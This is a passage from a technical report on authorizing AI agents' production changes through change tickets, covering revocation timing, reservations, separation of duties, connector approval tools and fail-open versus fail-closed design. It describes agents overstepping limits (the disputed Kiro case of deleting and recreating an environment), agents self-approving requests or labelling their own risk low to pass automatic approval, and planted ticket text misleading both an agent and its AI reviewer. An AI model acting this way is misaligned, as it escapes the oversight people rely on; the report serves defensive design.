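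In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), Park and Sandhu observed that access control usually makes one decision, before access begins, and does not check again. Their general model adds decisions during access, made continuously or at intervals, so that a system can end access immediately if the right to it no longer holds. The model also covers conditions such as the time of day. Park and Sandhu noted that systems rarely implemented ongoing authorization. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) cites later policy engines that did, and extends the idea to agents, whose freedom to act would grow or shrink with the current evidence about them.

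A system can cut off a music stream at any second without harm, but a half-finished migration may leave a database in a worse state than either a finished one or none. The company has three ways to handle the call at 23:30:

| Rule | Result for the 40-minute migration | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse late starts | The gateway denies the call, because the latest start is 23:20 | It depends on an estimate of the duration |
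| Check between steps | With eight five-minute steps, six finish by midnight and two wait for another window | Every stopping point has to leave the database usable |
| Stop midway | orders-db cancels the migration at midnight | Undoing 30 minutes of work may itself take a long time |

AWS's tool for scheduled maintenance supports the first and last of these rules. A window's owner sets a cutoff before the window ends, after which no task may start. In the example from AWS's *Create a maintenance window (console)*, a three-hour window starts at 3 PM with a one-hour cutoff, so no task can start after 5 PM. Originally, every task that had started ran to completion, even past the end of the window, as AWS explained in a blog post. AWS (2021) then added a setting for whether tasks still running at the cutoff continue or stop.

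Stopping a migration midway can keep the database busy longer than letting it finish. If orders-db needs as long to undo the work as it took to do it, a migration cancelled at midnight, 30 minutes in, keeps the database busy until 00:30, 20 minutes later than if it had been left alone. For a migration that can't stop safely, it is better to refuse late starts and leave a margin in case the estimate is wrong. Allowing 60 minutes for a 40-minute job would put the latest start at 23:00. The job that fills in old delivery dates is suited to checks between batches, since each batch of rows is complete in itself. Those checks would also catch a withdrawn approval, which a cutoff on start times can't do.

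### Rechecks, version checks and atomic checks

The simplest way to catch a withdrawal is to read the record again just before sending the command. In the sequence at the start of this section, a second read at 22:10:00.9 would have shown that the lead had withdrawn the approval 0.4 seconds earlier. A withdrawal at 22:10:02 would still have come too late to stop the migration.

Databases and web services offer another remedy, the conditional write. The request names the resource version the caller expects, and the target applies the change only if that version is still current. HTTP's standard header for this is If-Match. Because the target compares and writes in one operation, no other change can occur between the two steps. If the approval was for version 7 of the table "orders" and another engineer has since altered the table, orders-db rejects the migration.

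A conditional write misses a withdrawn approval, however. The withdrawal changes a field in the ticketing tool but leaves the table at version 7, so the condition still holds. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* with agents that fixed bugs in real software and then published the code. The release owner withdrew approval for production after the agents had read it. A release service that checked only the code repository's state published all twelve changes from three of the models. All twelve passed their tests, so measuring task success would not have revealed the problem. A second service, which also checked the approval in the same operation as the publication, published none of them.

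For orders-db, a check of this kind could be a transaction, a group of database operations that take effect together or not at all:

```
begin transaction
  lock the approval record for CHG-1042
  if the approval is withdrawn or the window has closed:  cancel
  apply migration 0187
commit
```

The lock makes anyone who tries to change the approval wait until the transaction ends. If the migration takes 40 minutes, the lead could wait up to 40 minutes to withdraw approval, and by then the change is permanent. Moving the check to immediately before the commit would shorten the lock to a moment. The window test would then catch the migration that started at 23:30, but only after orders-db had done all the work.

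Santos-Grueiro compared such checks in three small services that each held both the approvals and the data. Each defence should have refused twelve of the changes tested. A final recheck separate from the write let nine of them through, including every one that lost its authority after the recheck, while checks inside the write let none through. Services that did the whole check themselves were as safe as those with CommitGate in front of them, so a company doesn't need a new product if its target service can do the whole check itself.

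In a test with LangChain, the facts behind an approval changed while the agent's call was waiting for a person's answer. Once the answer came, the framework ran the call without giving the model another turn, so a more attentive agent would not have prevented this. The models presented 28 writes this way, and LangChain applied all 28 without authority. With CommitGate's checks added, it applied none.

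### Reservations between two systems

CHG-1042 is in the ticketing tool and the table is in orders-db. Different teams usually run such systems, often from different suppliers, and no single transaction covers both. A reservation carries the permission from one to the other. It is a short-lived, single-use permission that the ticketing tool, or a small service in front of it, derives from the approval:

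1. The gateway asks for a reservation for the exact change.
2. The approval service confirms that the approval is still in force. It signs a reservation that names the approval, the change, the table's version, an expiry time and a number that it will never use again.
3. The gateway sends the migration and the reservation to orders-db.
4. In one transaction, orders-db verifies the reservation and the table's version, records the number as used, and applies the migration.

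If the lead withdraws approval before the second step, the approval service issues no reservation, but if the lead withdraws it afterward, the reservation remains usable until it expires. Santos-Grueiro proved that when the reservation's lifetime is τ and each system's clock is within ε of the true time, orders-db can accept the reservation for at most τ + 2ε after the approval service issued it.

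The clock error counts twice because the two clocks can be wrong in opposite directions. Suppose a reservation lasts 10 seconds and each clock can be off by up to 0.05 seconds. If the approval service's clock is 0.05 seconds fast, it sets an expiry time that is really 10.05 seconds away. If the clock of orders-db is 0.05 seconds slow, it reaches that time another 0.05 seconds late. If approval is withdrawn immediately after a reservation is issued, orders-db could therefore still accept a write for 10.1 seconds, though only one per outstanding reservation. Stopping a change at once would require reservations that the approval service can cancel, or a commit that both systems coordinate.

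Santos-Grueiro tested five defences on this kind of arrangement, with one service for approvals and another for tickets that an agent wanted to edit. Five models each prepared the same edit three times for every combination of four situations and five defences, which makes 300 runs. The approval then changed while the ticket stayed at version 7. All 15 runs of each combination ended the same way:

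| Defence | Approval unchanged | Approval replaced by a new, valid one | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn after the last check | Unauthorized edits in 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Applied | Applied | Applied | Applied | 30 |
| Version check (If-Match) | Applied | Applied | Applied | Applied | 30 |
| Recheck by the client | Applied | Applied | Refused | Applied | 15 |
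| Recheck in stages, separate from the write | Applied | Applied | Refused | Applied | 15 |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Applied | Applied | Refused | Refused | 0 |

The version check did no better than no defence, because the ticket never changed. The rechecks failed only when the approval disappeared after they had run. All five defences allowed the edit when it had a valid approval, so the reservation's safety didn't come from refusing legitimate work.

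The 300 runs are better read as 20 results, each repeated 15 times. Each model copied out a prepared edit before the approval changed, so the outcome depended on the situation and the defence, not on the model. The withdrawals all came before the approval service issued a reservation. Santos-Grueiro tested the harder case, a withdrawal while a reservation was still valid, only with a simulated clock. A reservation issued at tick 10 was due to expire at tick 12, and the approval was withdrawn at tick 11. The target still accepted the reservation at tick 12 and refused it at tick 13, as the proof predicts.

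### What the extra step costs in time

CommitGate added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the admission check in a typical request, compared with a simpler program that used the same reservations. This figure therefore excludes the time taken by the reservations themselves. The complete path, from the first check to the finished write, typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds, including about 2 to 3 milliseconds from putting the two services on separate cloud machines. These delays are negligible for a 40-minute migration but might matter when an agent makes thousands of small writes.

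Contention is a bigger problem. When 16 workers tried to change the same target at the same moment, only one in 16 attempts (6.25%) succeeded. Every worker's permission specified the target's current version, so once the first write created a new version, the other 15 permissions were out of date. With four workers, 25% of attempts succeeded. Longer reservations made no difference, because waiting can't make an old version current again. When the 16 workers each had a separate target and ten-second reservations, all of their attempts succeeded.

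The refusals were correct, since nobody had approved the other 15 changes for the new version. But a company that has 16 agents changing one table would mostly get refusals and repeated requests for approval. Ordered approvals and narrower binding, the remedies for an agent that invalidates its own approvals, would help here too.

A shorter reservation lifetime limits how long a withdrawn approval can still be used, but the reservation may expire before anyone uses it. When one program ran all 16 workers on a desktop computer, the typical wait between issue and use was 342 milliseconds, so almost no attempt succeeded with a 100-millisecond lifetime. Giving each worker its own program cut the wait to about 21 milliseconds. In the cloud tests, which used that arrangement, more than 95% of attempts on separate targets succeeded with a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, and nearly all did with 300.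 The longest wait in those contention tests was 361 milliseconds. A one-second lifetime would have been enough there, but Santos-Grueiro did not test services in different data-centre zones, sustained contention or failures of the approval service.

### Using an approval only once

An approval for CHG-1042 should allow one run of the migration. If two copies of the agent start at the same time, each may find the approval unused. Park and Sandhu's model also covers rights that run out with use. It describes them with "mutable" attributes, such as a prepaid balance, which change as a result of access.

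KedgeFlow gives every approved action a single-use allowance. Several gateways share one store of allowances, and a gateway must change an allowance from "unclaimed" to "claimed" before it can obtain a credential for the target. The store checks and changes the allowance in one step, so only one gateway can claim it. A replacement permission for the same action uses the same allowance, so an agent cannot get a second run by asking for a new permission.

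He and Yu tested the store by having 32 or 128 clients compete for each allowance at once. The clients made 6,560 attempts on 82 allowances, and exactly 82 succeeded, one for each. In a separate test, 32 simultaneous calls to a gateway produced one change in a mock target. These tests support the logic for claiming an allowance, but they do not establish how it behaves when machines fail or lose contact with each other.

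Single use has two gaps that each company must close on its own. If an engineer files the same migration under two change requests, KedgeFlow creates two allowances and does not detect that they cover the same work. And if somebody rolls the store back to an old backup, used allowances become available again.

A claimed allowance says nothing about what the target does with the request. He and Yu therefore ask each connection to a target to declare one of three levels of guarantee:

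| Level | What happens | Possible example for orders-db |
|---|---|---|
| A | The target checks a condition and makes the change in one step | A migration whose transaction also tests the table's version |
| B | The gateway checks again before sending, and the condition can still change afterwards | A call that asks the cloud provider to resize the database |
| C | The gateway can only observe the effect after the target has accepted the request | A restore job that the provider accepts now and runs later |

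The level applies to one action through one route, so the same database can have actions at all three levels. Even level A, which KedgeFlow's mock target met, protects only the condition the target tests, and that protection fails if another client can change the table without passing the test.

### When the response never arrives

Suppose orders-db receives the migration, but the connection breaks before the database replies. The gateway can't determine whether the column exists. Sending the migration again could run it twice. That would be harmless for some changes but serious for others, such as a script that adds 10% to every price.

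When KedgeFlow can't tell whether an action took effect, it records the outcome as unknown and keeps the allowance claimed. In one test, the mock target made the change and then returned an error. The gateway refused the agent's retry, which had a new request number, so the target changed only once. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends keeping a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the authorization behind it, so that later decisions can account for an effect that may already have happened. It also warns that a service may block a duplicate request without reporting whether the original finished.

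To settle the question, somebody has to query the target. Finding a column called "promised_date" in the table "orders" isn't enough, because another engineer may have added it. He and Yu accept only evidence that identifies the particular attempt. For orders-db, the migration could write its attempt number to a history table in the same transaction that adds the column, so finding the number there would show that the migration took effect.

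If the number is missing, the migration may still be running. The team has to confirm that orders-db has ended the session before retrying, and the retry needs a new allowance. The same applies if the gateway crashes. He and Yu list five points at which it could crash, from just after the claim to just after the target's reply. The allowance stays claimed at each point, which is safe, but a person has to find out what happened.

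### What a late withdrawal can still stop

The effect of a withdrawal depends on how far the change has got:

| State of the migration | What withdrawing CHG-1042 can do |
|---|---|
| The agent has not called yet | The next check denies the call |
| The gateway has checked but not sent it | A recheck, or the refusal of a reservation, stops it |
| It is waiting in a queue or a scheduled job | Only a check at the target is sure to stop it |
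| orders-db is running it | Somebody can cancel it, and orders-db has to undo the work |
| orders-db has committed it | Nothing: removing the column is a new change that needs its own approval |

Work that an agent has already queued can continue after the agent is stopped, which people tend to overlook. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a controller that cancels a task, revokes its access token and confirms that the agent's process has ended. But another service has already accepted a message from the agent, and it makes the change anyway.

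The proposed remedy is a fence, a marker at the target that makes it refuse anything authorized before a certain point. For CHG-1042, withdrawing the approval could raise a counter in orders-db from 4 to 5, and the database would then refuse every request that carries a 4. Tests with simulated services used a change that the agent had scheduled earlier. The target still accepted the change in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired the authorization at its source, but rejected it in two runs that added a fence.

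When a company has many targets, a withdrawal is complete only when a fence is in place at every one. Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore returns one of three results: the old authorization can no longer cause a change, it still can, or the evidence is insufficient. A timeout never counts as success. If a supplier's system can't be queried or fenced and its permissions don't expire, the result stays "insufficient", and the team lead should not be told that the withdrawal has taken effect.

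### Two approved changes at the same time

None of these remedies prevents the conflict described earlier, in which two agents with valid approvals each remove a machine, leaving the service with one when it needs two. A recheck passes because neither approval has changed. Each agent uses its own allowance once, and each machine is still at the version named in its approval. Only the number of remaining machines changes, and neither approval refers to that number.

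Rechecking that number would help only if the agents acted one at a time. If both gateways count three machines at 22:10:00 and both act at 22:10:01, one machine remains. He and Yu conclude that the agents need a shared reservation of capacity, and that the target has to check the number of available machines in the same step as the removal. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* also proposes reservations for purchasing agents that share one permitted quantity. Before each purchase, the system sets aside part of that quantity so that no other agent can use it.

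With three machines and two required, the service has one machine to spare:

| Event | Spare machines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A reserves a machine | 1 becomes 0 | Agent A may go ahead |
| Agent B asks for a reservation | 0 | The system refuses |
| The response to agent A's command gets lost | 0 | The reservation stays in place |
| An engineer confirms that agent A's machine is back in service | 0 becomes 1 | Agent B may ask again |

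The third row is the easiest to get wrong. If the system released the reservation when agent A's command timed out, agent B could remove a second machine while the first might already be gone. A company that builds shared reservations therefore has to accept that one lost response can block every other removal until somebody finds out what happened to the first machine.

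## Who can write the records that grant permission

Every check on the migration compares the agent's call with CHG-1042 or the calendar and assumes that those records are right. Someone who can edit the records can therefore pass the checks without touching orders-db, the gateway or the policy. A review of the database's access list would miss these people, because their access is to the ticketing tool and the calendar:

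| Change to the records | Who would normally make it | Other accounts that may be able to | What it could let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| File CHG-1042 | An engineer on the orders team | The agent, or the deployment pipeline | Nothing until somebody approves the request |
| Replace the migration file or the target | The requester | An AI tool that drafts tickets | A different change under the old approval |
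| Approve the request | The lead of the database team | An automatic approval rule, or an assistant using the lead's account | Whatever the request describes |
| Move the window | The requester or a change manager | A scheduling program | The migration on Friday afternoon |
| Remove a freeze from the calendar | The operations team | The program that imports calendar events | Changes during a forbidden period |
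| Change the list of approvers | The owner of the orders service | The program that updates the company's inventory | An approval from somebody the company never chose |

Most of the accounts in the third column are service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people. Administrators often give these accounts broad rights when connecting two products, then forget about the accounts. The gateway also has a service account, which should only be able to read tickets. If that account could also write tickets, anyone who took over the gateway could create the approval that the gateway then checks.

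The list of approvers is easy to overlook because it may be outside the ticket. Stanford University's *Establishing Change Management for Your Service* describes a setup in ServiceNow, a widely used IT ticketing platform, where each service's inventory record names its approvers. Their authority depends on the change's risk level, which ranges from low to very high. In a setup like this, anyone who can edit the inventory can appoint an approver, and someone who can lower a request's risk level may be able to send it to a less demanding approver.

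### Separation of duties for agents

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. In a finance department, for example, the clerk who enters an invoice can't also approve its payment. Under this rule, the agent may draft the request for CHG-1042, because a draft doesn't authorize any action. The agent must not approve the request, alter it after approval, or share an identity with the approver.

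Companies can easily break the identity rule by accident. Atlassian offers a connector that lets AI assistants work in its ticketing tools, Jira and Jira Service Management, with the user's existing permissions. If the database team lead connects an assistant, it may be able to approve whatever the lead can approve. The ticket would then list the lead as the approver, even if the lead never opened it.

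The opposite problem is one person with two accounts. Suppose an engineer starts the agent, the agent files CHG-1042 under its own account, and the engineer approves it. A rule that the requester and approver must differ would accept this, although nobody else has looked at the migration. The policy should therefore also compare the approver with the person responsible for the agent. The company could add these conditions to its Cedar policy, which so far tests only whether the status is "approved":

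```
context.facts.approver in Group::"database-leads" &&
context.facts.approver != context.facts.requester &&
context.facts.approver != context.facts.agentOwner
```

The gateway should get the group's members and the agent's owner from the staff directory, not from the ticket. These conditions still can't detect an assistant that acts through the lead's account. The ticketing tool could prevent that by requiring the approver to touch a physical security key, which software can't do.

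### The Kiro outage at Amazon

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025 involved an agent with an engineer's permissions. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Reuters in The Standard, engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. According to The Decoder, the newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

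Amazon disputes much of this. It attributes the outage to user error, a misconfigured role, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the disruption was "extremely limited", affecting only AWS Cost Explorer in one of its 39 regions, and drew no customer enquiries. It also denies the newspaper's report of a second outage at AWS. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) includes both the newspaper's report and Amazon's explanation of user error.

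The dispute is mainly about whether to blame the AI. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and it later required peer review for production access. It also pointed out that Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts. But if the engineer who started the task answers that request, no second person is involved. Neither account shows whether a reviewer would have noticed the planned deletion.

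### Approval as an ordinary tool

A connector gives an agent tools for working with another product, and a ticketing product's connector may include one that approves requests. Atlassian's *Supported tools* lists "decideJsmRequestApproval", which can "approve or decline a pending approval" in Jira Service Management. It belongs to a permission group called "write_jsm", along with the tools that create a request and move it to another stage. Administrators grant access by group, so they can't give an agent the tool that creates requests without also giving it the approval tool. The permissions of the account behind the connector still apply, so administrators can forbid approval there.

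An administrator won't see the approval tool in the connector's initial tool list, which Atlassian limits to a few primary tools to save space in the model's input. An agent finds the others by describing what it wants to do, then runs them through a general tool such as "executeWrite". A gateway rule that blocks "decideJsmRequestApproval" by name may therefore miss the call unless it also checks the arguments of "executeWrite". Atlassian offers a complete list for gateways that need one.

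The same connector also puts its tools for creating, approving and merging pull requests, which are proposed changes to source code, in a single group. The orders-db deployment pipeline relies on a second person's review before it applies a migration. Unless the repository's rules prevent it, an agent with these tools could propose, approve and merge a migration itself. Atlassian disables its Jira deletion tools by default but lists no such restriction for either of these groups.

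Atlassian reports that agents make more than five million tool calls a day through this connector. Nearly a third of them are writes, including new tickets and status updates. Atlassian doesn't give a separate figure for approvals.

*ServiceNow MCP Change Management Tools* documents a community-built ServiceNow connector that logs in with a single configured account. Its tools can create a change request, edit its state and its start and end dates, submit it for approval, and approve it. The sample prompts include scheduling a database upgrade and then approving it with the comment "implementation plan looks thorough".

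The code of a similar connector, published in Glama's *approve_change*, approves a request in three steps:

1. It searches for approval records that belong to the change request and takes the first result.
2. It sets that record to "approved" and adds a comment if the caller supplied one.
3. It sets the change request's state to "implement".

The function accepts an approver's identifier but never uses it. It doesn't check whether the approval record belongs to the account making the call, or whether someone has already rejected the request. If CHG-1042 needed approval from both the database team and the security team, the function would approve one record and try to move the request to "implement" anyway. ServiceNow may refuse either update, depending on the account's rights and the company's settings. The connector loads all of its tools, including the approval tool, unless the operator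 chooses a smaller package, according to its description on Glama.

Other connectors leave approval out. Workato's *ServiceNow ITSM MCP server* covers incidents and knowledge articles but doesn't support change management. This is a sensible limit for an agent that only needs to report problems, but an agent that also has a ServiceNow password could approve a request without the connector. The company should remove approval rights from the agent's ServiceNow account, and can test this by trying to approve a dummy request from that account.

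### Edits after approval

An agent that can't approve anything may still be able to edit an approved request, for example by replacing the migration file.

An edit to anything the approver relied on should therefore void the approval. The ticketing tool should set the status back to "awaiting approval", notify the approver and keep the earlier version for auditors. The digest described earlier would show that a file had changed, but not that the window had moved from Saturday night to Friday afternoon. Moving the window should still void the approval, because the lead may have agreed to Saturday knowing that few customers would be ordering and a database engineer would be on duty.

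If the ticketing tool can't reset the status, the gateway can check the ticket's history. Atlassian's connector, for instance, can retrieve every change to a Jira ticket's fields, and a gateway could use such a history to find the latest edit to a protected field. The policy would then need one more condition:

```
context.facts.lastProtectedEdit <= context.facts.approvedAt
```

The protected fields for CHG-1042 are the operation, the migration file, the target, the implementer, the window, the risk level, and the rollback plan. Comments can stay open to everyone.

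Some edits only take permission away, and these need fewer restrictions. Any engineer on the orders team could be allowed to put CHG-1042 on hold, shorten its window or declare a freeze on orders-db, because a mistake would usually cause only a delay. Lifting the hold or the freeze gives permission back, so it should need the same authority as an approval. If a tool controls both kinds of edit with one "edit" right, anyone who can place a hold can also lift it.

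### Ticket text and approval data

A ticket contains text that people wrote for each other and fields that software can read. An agent needs the text to understand its task, but an outsider may have written part of that text, because some service desks accept requests from customers. He and Yu require the component that admits requests to separate this text from approvals that the component can authenticate independently.

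Text can also mislead an agent when nobody intends harm. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported that Amazon's retail website crashed because an AI agent took "inaccurate advice" from an old wiki. Nolan reported that Amazon has acknowledged that a recent retail incident involved AI but maintains that the cause was unrelated to AI. A change plan can also go out of date. If CHG-1042 still contained instructions for an earlier version of the migration, the agent might follow them, and the gateway would have to catch the difference.

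CloudBees' *Query a ServiceNow change request for approval* shows how a deployment pipeline can rely on approval data instead of ticket text. The pipeline logs in to ServiceNow with its own credentials, looks up the request by number, and waits until the state field, the approval field, or both match the values the user specified.

The function on Glama sets a request's state to "implement" after approving only one record, so a pipeline that watched only the state could go ahead while another team's approval was still pending. The approval field is a better test, but its value is only as trustworthy as the accounts that can write it. If the agent's account can set the field to "approved", the pipeline will be relying on the agent's own claim.

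### Flaws in the ticketing platform

Even when permissions are set correctly, a flaw in the platform may let an attacker act as another user. ServiceNow disclosed a critical flaw of this kind in January 2026. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), it could let someone who hadn't logged in impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. It affected ServiceNow's AI agents and the programming interface of its chat assistant. The company had updated the systems it hosts in October 2025, and it supplied the fix to customers who run their own. CyberScoop reported that the company had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix.

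Another flaw, disclosed in August 2026, could in certain circumstances let someone who hadn't logged in create or modify data beyond what ServiceNow intended. In a notice reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18886* (2026), ServiceNow reported that it had deployed a fix and knew of no exploitation of its customers' systems.

ServiceNow's descriptions don't mention change requests, so it is unclear whether an attacker could have forged an approval through either flaw. But an attacker impersonating a team lead is a serious risk to the check on CHG-1042, because the ticket would name the right approver and meet every condition on the approver. A company that lets tickets authorize access to production should install security updates for its ticketing tool as quickly as for the database.

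Part of the approval can also stay outside the platform. The lead could sign the digest of the exact change with a physical key, and the gateway could verify the signature itself. An attacker who controlled the ticketing tool could then change the status but couldn't produce the signature. This approach has a limit too. He and Yu acknowledge that their design fails if an attacker takes over an issuer whose approvals the gateway accepts.

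### AI on the approving side

AI tools now write much of the material that approvers read. ServiceNow's *Change request plans AI agent* describes a tool that drafts the plans for implementing, testing and undoing a change, along with the justification and the analysis of risk and impact. It shows the user each draft, revises it on request and, once the user agrees, writes it into the change request. That agreement covers the wording of the draft and shouldn't count as approval of the change, even if the user is an authorized approver.

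Software can also approve a request without a person. GitLab's *Integrated Change Management* describes a link between GitLab's deployment pipelines and ServiceNow that creates change requests and approves those that meet set criteria. This suits standard changes because the software applies the criteria the same way each time.

Approval criteria are unreliable if the agent can supply the values they check. Suppose the company automatically approves any migration of orders-db if its risk is "low" and its tests have passed. If the agent writes the risk assessment, it can get its migration approved by labeling it low-risk, whether deliberately or by mistake. The company could instead set the risk with a fixed rule, under which adding an optional column is low-risk and deleting a column is high-risk. The test result should come directly from the build system.

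Using another AI model to assess the agent's proposal adds less protection if the two models make the same mistakes. Models from one family may share training data and misread an ambiguous ticket in the same way. With invented figures, suppose 2% of the agent's migrations contain a serious fault:

```
faulty changes approved  =  share with a fault × share of faults missed

mostly different mistakes:   0.02 × 0.10  =  0.002,  or 2 in 1,000
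many shared mistakes:        0.02 × 0.50  =  0.010,  or 10 in 1,000
```

A reviewing model that catches 90% of faults in code written by people might catch only half of those in the agent's code. The company should therefore test the reviewer on faults this agent has made.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* calls the use of one language model to guard another a circular dependency, because planted instructions that mislead the agent may also mislead its judge. Choosing a reviewer model from a different supplier may reduce shared mistakes, but both models would still read the same hostile ticket. The results of Kodathala and colleagues suggest that it helps to give the reviewer the migration file and the facts that the gateway has fetched, rather than the agent's description.

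Human approvers may also approve requests without reading them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent products and notes that a single coding task can trigger dozens of them. It compares these prompts with browser security warnings, which people in earlier research clicked through more than 90% of the time without reading. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that colleagues rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". That is one person's impression, but it is easy to see why a reviewer might be tempted to approve a long, fluent plan without reading it.

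Careful reading doesn't catch every problem either. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code-review software, told Nolan about AI-generated code that looked valid but was based on false assumptions about the company's system. Loker said the code might have passed a quick review and would have taken down the production database.

A team lead can realistically review one short migration file, exactly which database it will change, the change window, and a test result for that file. The lead may also know things that the file and an AI summary leave out. For example, the plan for undoing CHG-1042 is to remove the new column. A lead who knows that the shop will start storing promised delivery dates in it at midnight would see that removing the column on Sunday would also delete the dates promised to customers overnight.

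## Outages of the record system and urgent changes

If the ticketing tool is down at 22:00 on Saturday, the gateway can't fetch CHG-1042 to confirm the approval. The agent then can't run migration 0187, even if orders-db is healthy, a team lead has reviewed the migration line by line, and nobody objects to it. A state check gives every protected action what AWS calls a "hard dependency" on the record system, meaning that an interruption of the record system directly interrupts the action.

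### How much work the dependency blocks

Suppose the gateway and the decision point each work 99.95% of the time, and the ticketing tool's interface works 99.5% of the time. A protected change needs all three at once. If they fail independently, their availabilities multiply:

```
without the ticketing tool:  0.9995 × 0.9995          =  about 99.90%
with the ticketing tool:     0.9995 × 0.9995 × 0.995  =  about 99.40%

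blocked time in 30 days (720 hours):
without the ticketing tool:  0.10% × 720  =  0.7 hours
with the ticketing tool:     0.60% × 720  =  4.3 hours
```

Running a second copy of the gateway and of the decision point would hardly help. Even if the copies never failed together, the blocked time would fall only to 3.6 hours, all of it caused by the ticketing tool. Google's rule of thumb, published in ACM Queue (2017), is that a critical dependency should have one more nine of availability than the service that relies on it. By that rule, to keep protected changes available 99.9% of the time, the company would need a ticketing tool with 99.99% availability, or about four minutes of downtime a month.

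Assuming the outages are independent makes little difference to the total, which would be 3.6 hours if all the outages coincided and 4.3 if none did. It matters much more whether the ticketing tool fails at the same time as orders-db. If both rely on one network or login service, a single fault could break the database and block its repair. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* warns that such calculations give only a rough order of magnitude.

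### Failing closed and failing open

When the gateway can't complete a check, it can deny the call (fail closed) or allow it (fail open). Failing open keeps work moving, but an attacker can then get a call allowed by blocking the check. In Google's example, a database of revoked credentials accepts all properly signed credentials whenever it can't reach a separate time service, so an attacker who floods the network links between them can use credentials that the company revoked long ago.

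The choice should depend on how much harm an unapproved action could do and whether the team could undo it. The Coder Cafe describes a service that must approve machine reboots and rejects them when it lacks the information to decide. An online shop might reasonably fail open in a check that only affects product recommendations. For orders-db, the company could set the rule for each kind of action:

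| Action | Harm if nobody approved it | Can the team undo it? | When the ticketing tool is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the error log | Little | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Export customers' addresses | Serious | No | Deny |
| Pause the job that fills in old delivery dates | A delay | Yes | Allow |
| Apply migration 0187 | Moderate | Yes, until the shop uses the new column | Allow with a recent copy of the approval |
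| Delete the table "orders" | Severe | Only from a backup | Deny, even with a copy |

Most reads can go ahead without a change request, so an agent can still diagnose a fault during an outage. But reads can lead to leaks, and leaking an address list is as hard to undo as deleting a table. In *Design for Least Privilege*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues rate read access to highly sensitive data as high-risk, the same as write access.

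The company should write these rules into its policy before an outage. A security principle reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SA-8(24) Secure Failure And Recovery* requires that neither a failure nor the response to it violate security policy. A gateway that follows a written rule for outages would comply with that principle, unlike an engineer who switches off the gateway to finish a migration.

The recent copy in the table is a compromise between the two settings. Google suggests that each server, instead of failing open, keep a local list of revoked credentials and use it until better data arrives. The gateway could similarly refresh its copy of each approval every minute and accept that copy for up to 15 minutes. A longer expiry would let the gateway keep using approvals through longer outages, but a withdrawn approval would also stay usable for longer.

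This helps more when outages are short. The copies would cover all 3.6 hours of the ticketing tool's downtime if it came as 36 six-minute outages, but at most the first 15 minutes if it came as a single outage. In either case, they would not cover a request that somebody approved after an outage began. The team lead also needs a way to stop the migration while the ticketing tool is down, such as a rule at the gateway that forbids all changes to orders-db.

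### The Kubernetes failure setting

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software on a group of machines, called a cluster. Its API server can send requests to create, update or delete something in the cluster to an admission webhook, a separate service that accepts or rejects them. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes a setting, "failurePolicy", that determines what happens to a request if the webhook returns an error or doesn't respond in time. "Fail", the default, rejects the request, and "Ignore" lets it continue. The API server waits 10 seconds for a response by default, and administrators can set this timeout to between 1 and 30 seconds.

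Two policy products for Kubernetes, Kyverno and Gatekeeper, have opposite defaults for when their webhooks are down. Kyverno's *Policy Settings* gives the default as "Fail", while Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* gives it as "Ignore", which means Gatekeeper stops enforcing its rules during the outage and relies on a later audit to find violations. This works for a badly configured program that somebody can correct the next day, but not for a deleted table, because an audit can't restore it.

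One cluster can use both settings. In an example from Kubernetes, one webhook covers most requests and fails open, while another covers changes to access rights and fails closed. Users with a permission called "breakglass" skip the second webhook. A company could give that permission to its on-call engineers but not to agents.

Some webhooks fill in or correct fields in a request instead of approving or denying it. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends letting these fail open and using a separate control to validate the result. If the company had a service that added a risk rating to each call on orders-db, that service could fail open too, as long as the decision point denied any call without a rating.

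Kubernetes also counts requests rejected because a webhook failed separately from requests rejected by a working webhook. With a similar count at the gateway, the company could replace the estimate of 4.3 hours with a measurement.

### When the agent must repair the system that authorizes it

Suppose the ticketing tool keeps its tickets in a database called tickets-db, which the gateway also protects. The database's disk fills up, tickets-db stops, and an agent proposes to enlarge the disk. The gateway looks for an approved change request, but the ticketing tool can't return one while tickets-db is down. If the gateway fails closed, it blocks the agent from making the repair that would bring tickets-db back.

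Gatekeeper's documentation describes the same deadlock in Kubernetes. If someone deletes every machine in a cluster, the Gatekeeper servers stop too. Adding a machine requires Gatekeeper's approval, but Gatekeeper needs a machine to run on. An administrator can break the deadlock by deleting Gatekeeper's webhook configuration. This is always possible because Kubernetes never sends changes to webhook configurations through webhooks, an exception that Red Hat attributes to the risk of making a cluster unrecoverable. But another program may be set to restore the configuration automatically, which would undo the repair.

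Other loops are harder to spot. The Kubernetes documentation describes a webhook that rejects any new program without a certain label, even though its own program lacks that label. The webhook runs normally until its machine fails, then blocks its own replacement. Two webhooks that check each other can't restart if both stop at the same time. zwindler, who writes about running Kubernetes, lost all access to a cluster's API server during a routine upgrade because of a deadlock between Kyverno and new networking features in Kubernetes. The problem looked at first like a network fault.

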